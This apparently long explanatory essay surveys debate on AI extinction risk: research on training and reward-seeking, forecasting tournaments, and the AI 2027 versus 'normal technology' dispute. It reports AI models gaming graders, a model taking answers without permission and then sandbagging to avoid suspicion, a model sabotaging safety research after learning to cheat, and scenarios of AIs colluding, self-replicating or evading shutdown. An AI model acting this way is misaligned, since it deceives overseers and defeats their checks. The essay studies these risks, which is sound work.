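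The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken early and late in a training run designed to make it more capable. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
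| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model loyal to OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, since the leadership wanted honesty in the first condition and a finished task in the second. The late snapshot overwhelmingly followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 programming tests with trivial preferences, such as which quotation mark to use. When the documents gave users and OpenAI's leadership conflicting preferences and didn't mention the grader, the model's behaviour changed little over the run. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply become more suggestible.

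The snapshots had received no safety training, and o3 is an old model, so these percentages don't describe the systems people use today. But they show what this kind of training can instil by itself. Newer models have done similar things. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

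The study supports Yudkowsky and Soares because it found that training gave the model a substitute for the intended goal, and that the model's honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded. But the substitute is less alien than they predict. Students who learn what their examiner likes are similar, and they are usually harmless while the examiner is sensible and watching. The danger comes when nobody is grading, the grader is wrong, or a system could seize control of the grading. Further training may not help much, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants already gets the top score, so training has nothing to correct.

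Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader wants helps in many kinds of task. More varied training could strengthen it further. If a developer spreads 10,000 exercises evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind can be useful in 1,000 of them. If the exercises cover 1,000 kinds, the trick can be useful in only 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 either way, but so is sincerely trying to do what the developers want. Variety therefore needn't favour reward-seeking over sincerity, except where the grader makes mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit.

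Optimists can cite an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained a model on programming exercises that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging AI safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with one line added to the instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

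The likely reason is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating learns to break rules in general, while a model rewarded for permitted cheating learns only to cheat at these exercises. Højmark and colleagues call the technique, known as inoculation prompting, a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. Even so, the researchers noticed a fault, learned something about its cause and greatly reduced it with a single sentence. If developers couldn't influence how goals form, such a simple remedy should not have worked. The experiment does not show that developers will notice every fault in time.

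### One chance

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground as often as they like, but after launch they can't walk over and fix it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* considers the reply that engineers can send a probe new software by radio. An antenna helps, but it can fail or depend on whatever has gone wrong. NASA lost its Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 because a software update overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. For AI, the equivalent of the launch is the moment when a system could defeat any attempt to correct it.

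Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal from these, according to a comment on the same essay.

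The distinction matters because the outcome depends heavily on how much developers learn beforehand. Suppose a superintelligence could have 20 serious faults, and each fault that remains when it becomes too powerful to correct has a 30% chance of being fatal. Suppose also that developers fix every fault that shows up in weaker systems.

| Share of faults that show up early | Chance of surviving |
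|---|---|
| None | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 99% | 94% |

In the middle row, each fault has a 10% chance of staying hidden, and a hidden fault has a 30% chance of being fatal. Each of the 20 faults therefore has a 3% chance of being fatal, and the chance that none is fatal is 0.97^20, or 0.54. Every row assumes only one critical try, so Yudkowsky and Soares can be right about that and still be wrong that catastrophe is nearly certain. But even if nine in ten faults were caught, humanity's odds of avoiding catastrophe would be little better than even.

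The evidence so far suggests that many faults show up early, since developers have seen flattery, cheating and reward-seeking in systems too weak to do irreversible harm. But nobody can count the faults that appear only in a system able to take over. The pace of progress also limits how many generations of systems developers can learn from. As a warning, MIRI cites the board game Go, in which AI went in about a year from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best.

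Geoffrey Irving, a longtime AI safety researcher, states the problem of timing in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, which is alarming but far below the near-certainty expressed in the book.

### Getting AI to do the research

Developers might get more alignment research done before the critical try by using AI to do it. People working at their own speed could never keep up with a fast takeoff. According to *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, hopes that automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

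*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins its objection with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. People who don't understand alignment may, like the client, ask for the wrong thing, and then accept an answer that only looks right.

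The analogy is too pessimistic about delegation in general. No single person could design an airliner, and people routinely buy complicated things they couldn't make. But airlines can rely on test flights, and manufacturers learn from crashes. Alignment research has fewer such checks, especially for systems that don't exist yet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. According to his *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people would have to be able to evaluate the results. They would also need AIs that don't intend to sabotage the work, or a way to get good work from AIs that do. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and he wants to use it to help with the rest.

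When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, mathematicians don't need to trust the AI, because a computer can verify every line. But nobody has a program that can verify that an AI's goals are safe, or even a precise statement of what such a program should check.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. This is a serious objection to handing over the whole problem at once, but a much less serious one to using weaker AI to find faults, run experiments and search through models' reasoning, since people can check that work. The proposal therefore still offers a way to learn faster before the critical try, but not yet a reason to expect that the problem will be solved in time.

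### Timothy Gowers works through the argument

In 2026 some prominent mathematicians became interested in the risk. That summer Jacob Tsimerman, who had written a taxonomy of extinction scenarios with Andrew Critch, received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Immediately afterwards he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He was afraid that AI might kill everyone, and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better theory, at least in the short term, but he wants people working on everything that might help.

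On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), Ben Green explains that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on what companies say. This makes them well placed to judge AI's abilities, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't make them experts on whether developers can control an AI's goals.

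Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, says he isn't an expert. Tsimerman asked him to join the new institute's scientific advisory panel, and he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes how he tried to find out. He had avoided the subject for years, partly because he was afraid of what he might have to do about it. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

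Gowers pictures a debate like this one in layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people when they first think about the issue. Above it are the usual replies, then the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when climate deniers repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone can look up in seconds, and he realised that his own arguments about AI had also come from the bottom layer.

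In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and it wasn't clear that it would have any. One reply is Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch without feeling anything. Later exchanges concern whether trained systems have lasting goals or only habits. Someone who knows only the first exchange will underestimate the argument. But the latest reply isn't necessarily the best one, and a long series of replies may just mean that there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

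Gowers had also resisted reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, until another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him a copy at a conference dinner. He finished it within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect, and useful for organising his thoughts. He writes that he is still far too uncertain about the risk to persuade anybody of a particular position, and hopes only to nudge a few people towards taking the problem seriously. His conversation with Yudkowsky was never released, and he thinks this is probably because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. Gowers thinks he might do a better job if Yudkowsky wants to try again.

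## Forecasters who tried to settle the odds in 2022 and 2023

Gowers worked through the arguments mostly on his own. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, instead brought together people who disagreed, rewarded them for giving good reasons, and recorded how much their estimates changed. Numerical estimates make it easy to see whether anyone has changed their mind, though some critics object to expressing such a risk as a single number.

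### The tournament of 2022

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk.

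The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. FRI rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a prediction about 2100 for decades, so many of the 172 questions were about the next few years.

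A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The figures for all causes come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
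| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from AI about eight times as likely. They also gave higher probabilities to extinction from nuclear war and disease, so part of this gap is not specific to AI, but the difference was much larger for AI. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

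Critics blamed the sample. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that the "AI experts" might include people who made robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says the sample did include well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so McCluskey may not have met them. Another participant, Damien Laird, complained that discussion within the teams faded over the months. The International Journal of Forecasting published a version of the study in 2025 as "Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk".

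### What AI researchers say in surveys

A survey can reach many more specialists but doesn't let them debate each other. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked each group of respondents one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

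| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. So two newspapers can both be right when one reports that AI researchers put the risk at 16% and the other reports that the typical researcher puts it at 5%.

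The median probability that researchers gave for extinction from losing control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI advances in general. But losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. As a group, the researchers made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, probably because naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered more than one of these questions.

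The researchers' answers about timing also depended on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events for comparison. AI researchers' estimates may be steadier than that, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still too small to read much into.

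Only 15% of the people contacted answered. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which could mean that the arguments are persuasive or that worried people spend more time on them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their median estimate therefore partly reflects first impressions.

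The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Two years later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported forecasts from FRI's new standing panel of experts. The median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and AI did so within a year.

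The same panel has since returned to the tournament's question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis already does more than assist, though the rapid scenario also requires physical skill, so someone who accepts the experts' figures should lean towards the higher one.

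### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

After the tournament, FRI tried to find out why the groups disagreed. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 22 participants formed two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups can't show how common either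 view is.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or an almost complete collapse of humanity's population or economy that lasted at least a million years.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. They read, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs, one from each group, for video calls every two weeks. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's view of the main dispute. FRI turned the best of them into forecasting questions.

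| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but little of that change came from the discussions. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' estimates barely changed, with the median rising and the mean falling.

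The strict definition explains some of the sceptics' confidence. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, about ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. But the concerned group's median was 32%, so most of the disagreement wasn't about whether a few people would survive.

### Whether they had misunderstood each other

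Alexander's criticism of the tournament suggested that sceptics might become more worried once they understood the arguments. FRI tested this by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: many unprecedented things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics also described the concerned group's case well, including the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless.

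However, the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. One reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online noticed the omission. It matters because each side thinks the other's scenario is the one that requires a long run of unlikely events.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. FRI also gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and three sessions with specialists who study it, but it reports nothing similar for the concerned group. The study was therefore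 a better test of whether the concerned group's arguments would persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

### How to score a crux

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 would bring their views closer together. To test this, FRI needed a way to measure how much the answer to a question would reduce a disagreement.

Call the main question U and the possible crux C. Each person gives a probability for U now, a probability for C, and a probability for U if C happens. Their probability for U if C doesn't happen then follows, because the two possible future estimates must average out to the present one:

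P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

A hypothetical worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%. She thinks the crux has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 35% if it did. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 22.5%, since 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.25. A hypothetical sceptic puts the risk at 1%, gives the crux a 10% chance and would raise his estimate to 6% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, his estimate must fall to about 0.44%.

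They disagree about how likely the crux is, so the method takes the geometric mean of their odds. Her odds are 1 to 4 and his are 1 to 9. The geometric mean is √(1/4 × 1/9) = 1/6. Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1 in 7, or about 14%.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the report's logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24.0 | 0.84 |
| If the crux happens | 35% | 6% | 29.0 | 0.62 |
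| If it doesn't | 22.5% | 0.44% | 22.1 | 0.92 |
| Average, weighted 1 to 6 | | | 23.0 | 0.88 |

If the crux happens, both become more worried, but she moves further, so the gap widens from 24 points to 29. The gap narrows only if the crux doesn't happen. On average, learning whether it happens narrows the gap by about one point.

A single crux rarely narrows the gap much more than this, because a person's current forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. Someone who expects to end up at 30% should already be at 30%. So if she and the sceptic agreed on how likely the crux was, the expected gap between them would stay at exactly 24 percentage points. It can shrink only if they disagree about that likelihood.

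Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure adds up what each person would gain, in a standard scoring rule for forecasts, by adopting the other's estimate if the other was right. For estimates a and b, it comes to:

D = (a − b) × ln(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The score of a crux is the share of D that the answer would remove on average. Here it is 1 − 0.88/0.84, or about −5%, so the crux moves the two further apart on this measure, even though it brought them closer in percentage points. Most likely nothing happens, and then the sceptic's estimate falls by more than half while hers falls by only a tenth. Her estimate goes from 25 times his to about 50 times.

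Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use percentage points, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The logarithmic scale is better for judging forecasters, since it separates a person who says one in a thousand from one who says one in a million. The choice of scale can determine whether a question counts as a crux.

A related score, the value of information, measures how much a question matters to one person. It compares what they would learn from the answer with what they would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. The answer to the invented crux would tell the worried forecaster about 1% as much as the oracle would. It would tell the sceptic 14% as much, since a 6% chance of catastrophe would be a drastic change from the sceptic's current view.

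### What the next few years could settle

The best crux in the study was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. It was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The median pair for this crux, under pseudonyms, were "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2%, and "Yael", from the concerned group, at 22.9%. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and would hardly change his mind either way. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if it happened and to 19.4% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement on the logarithmic scale, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert into 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. Averaging the two possible gaps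 in percentage points instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 points.

The pair's estimates would converge mainly if the danger didn't appear and Yael became a little less worried. If it did appear, the gap would widen to about 30 points. The 2026 incidents bear on this crux but don't settle it, since no model in Anthropic's four cases tried to avoid being shut down.

Several subjects that people often argue about were useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI models, and a partisan split over AI would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. AI's ability to do mathematics mattered little too. The concerned group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. AI now does this regularly, but the sceptics had said this would leave their estimate of the risk at about 0.1%,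 and the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried.

People would change their minds most if others like them did. Among the questions due for an answer by 2030, the best for changing the sceptics' minds was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The best for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If that happened, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Someone who trusts a group's judgement can reasonably assume that it changed its mind because of good new evidence, but such trust gives each side little reason to follow the other.

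These conditional forecasts are fragile. FRI asked participants how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two separate deadly events, the second deadlier than the first. When the concerned group had about ten minutes to answer, this condition raised their median forecast to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version, it lowered their median to 17%, perhaps because some expected such disasters to provoke a strong response. Since the same condition moved the forecast in opposite directions, the exact ranking of the cruxes deserves little trust.

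FRI also didn't ask how people would react if several things happened together. A dozen small surprises might change someone's view a lot even if none of them would do so alone. The study shows that no single question it tried would settle the dispute by 2030, but it doesn't rule out that the combined events up to then could.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and a severe fall in average well-being.

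| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' forecasts are medians, which is why they don't add up to 100%. The two groups gave similar odds of serious harm within a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, and differed mostly over when it would come. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

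The concerned group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely.

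Some of this agreement comes from changing the question. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself, with the concerned group giving a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 and the sceptics giving 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI and causing a severe fall in well-being, which they gave a 4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The sceptics weren't complacent about AI in general. One wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another that risks of 1% and 25% should lead to the same policy.

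If the two groups mainly disagree about when the danger would come, the sceptics' 0.12% is less reassuring than it looks. Later generations could still face a large risk, though people would have more time to reduce it.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think the deepest disagreement was about how to predict anything unprecedented. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, drove many large animals to extinction when they arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought this burden fell on the other.

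The choice of starting point alone can produce most of the gap. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 30%. The risk is then 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 95%, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The inputs are invented, but the results come close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations assume that the six events are independent. If each event makes the next more likely, the first result is too low and the second too high.

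Participants disagreed even about what the same event would imply. FRI asked how a year of 15% global economic growth by 2070 would change their estimate of the risk. Ten said it would raise it, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

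Readers of the FRI's summary disagreed about what to conclude from the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. On this view, the group's long arguments come from the position it has to defend, not from its members' temperament. Another reader agreed but thought the group still had a problem, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He saw the group's failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records as a very strong sign that its arguments were weak.

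That objection would be strong if good short-term forecasters were also good at predicting events decades away, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from political questions settled within two years.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores, which show that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

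| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

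The experts did better on these four results, though it is hard to say by how much. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities would. But the same rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so they count as little more than one surprise, and the ratio for one surprise is about 2.5.

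Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they weren't generally biased towards slow change.

FRI found no significant link between how accurately people answered these questions about 2024 and 2025 and how worried they were about long-term risk by 2100. This gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

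Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration justified their low estimates partly by arguing that dangerous AI would take longer to arrive than experts thought. AI progress has been faster than both groups expected, which weakens that argument. But the sceptics also doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, and scores in mathematics and reading are weak evidence on either question, so the sceptics could be badly wrong about the speed of AI and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

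Superforecasters have since changed their view of the timing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in the spring of 2026 the superforecasters on its panel expected AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work by 2047, if it does so this century, while the experts expected this by 2050. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts had.

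The question that mattered most to the sceptics of 2023 was whether superforecasters would become more worried about extinction. The median sceptic expected to raise their own estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster puts it at 5% or more in 2030, and to lower it to 0.02% otherwise.

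## What rival forecasters agreed on: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The Forecasting Research Institute found no single event before 2030 that would bring its two groups much closer to agreement. Two teams with opposed views of AI's future had a similar result in 2025, when they looked for disagreements about the next few years and found hardly any.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed story about the near future, based on extrapolated trends, wargames and advice from experts. By March 2027 in the story, the best AI writes software better than any person and 30 times as fast. AI then takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows within the year, while the United States and China race each other. In the "race" ending, each country relies on misaligned AI to defend it against the other country's AI, but the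 AIs make a deal with each other and humanity permanently loses control. In the "slowdown" ending, humanity narrowly avoids this, partly because a mediocre system for controlling AI gives it more time.

Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 55% thinly over later decades. That person considers 2027 the most likely year but thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

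Twelve days later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can and should keep control of it, as they do of other tools. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They don't predict what will follow the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers.

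### Why capable AI might spread slowly

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. They describe four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In the example from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the method is the language model and the product is an AI code editor. Individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually software might become extremely personalised.

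A different obstacle slows each stage. Companies can't always tell from a test whether a product will work. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to set insurance prices or estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because simple models are easier to check.

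Some learning also has to happen in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. Institutions can change even more slowly. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

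Greater intelligence might not help much if other steps stay slow. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover, eight years to test on patients and three years to reach most hospitals, 15 years in all. An AI that discovers drugs instantly cuts the total to 11 years. An AI a thousand times more intelligent leaves it at 11, unless it also finds a faster way of testing drugs and regulators accept it. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan wrote so little about recursive self-improvement. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after the essay, they explain that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

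The AI 2027 team replied that the most eager users, not the most cautious, will determine the speed of adoption. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. These figures are compatible, because millions of people can start using a tool long before it changes much of their work.

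The more important part of the reply is its claim that the story in *AI 2027* requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI. An AI company can use its newest model for research without anyone's permission, so hospitals' caution doesn't slow self-improvement. Anthropic's rapid automation of its own research in 2026 supports this, but it doesn't show how quickly the resulting AI could cure diseases or run factories, where the speed limits still apply. Kapoor and Narayanan left military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap because an arms race is one of the most likely reasons a government would ignore those limits.

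### Control without solved alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI even if nobody solves alignment, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. They rely on several ordinary precautions:

- Developers or outside auditors check a system before anyone uses it, and again at intervals.
- Software monitors the system as it works, and a person steps in when it behaves unexpectedly.
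- Each system gets access only to what its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.
- A system has to prove itself in unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

AI as Normal Technology uses phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords, to explain why it puts less weight on a model's own values. A model asked to write an email would need to know a lot about the user to tell whether the email was for phishing, and giving the model that information creates new risks. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work no matter who wrote the email.

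The AI 2027 team agree that such controls are useful while AI is near human level. For anything much more capable, they borrow a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone except Mossad. Intelligence agencies know this, so they carefully check their own staff's loyalty as well as securing their computers. The team think superintelligence will be an opponent like Mossad, and that the best defence is to make sure it never wants to attack.

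The evidence from 2026 shows weaknesses in the precautions but doesn't show that they can't work. Models were able to break into outside systems that summer because companies had failed to apply least privilege, which better engineering could fix. The requirement that a system prove itself in unimportant work has a deeper problem, because it would catch an AI that lacks common sense but not one that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards, as the late snapshot of o3 did. Such a system would pass every early test for as long as it understood that it was being tested.

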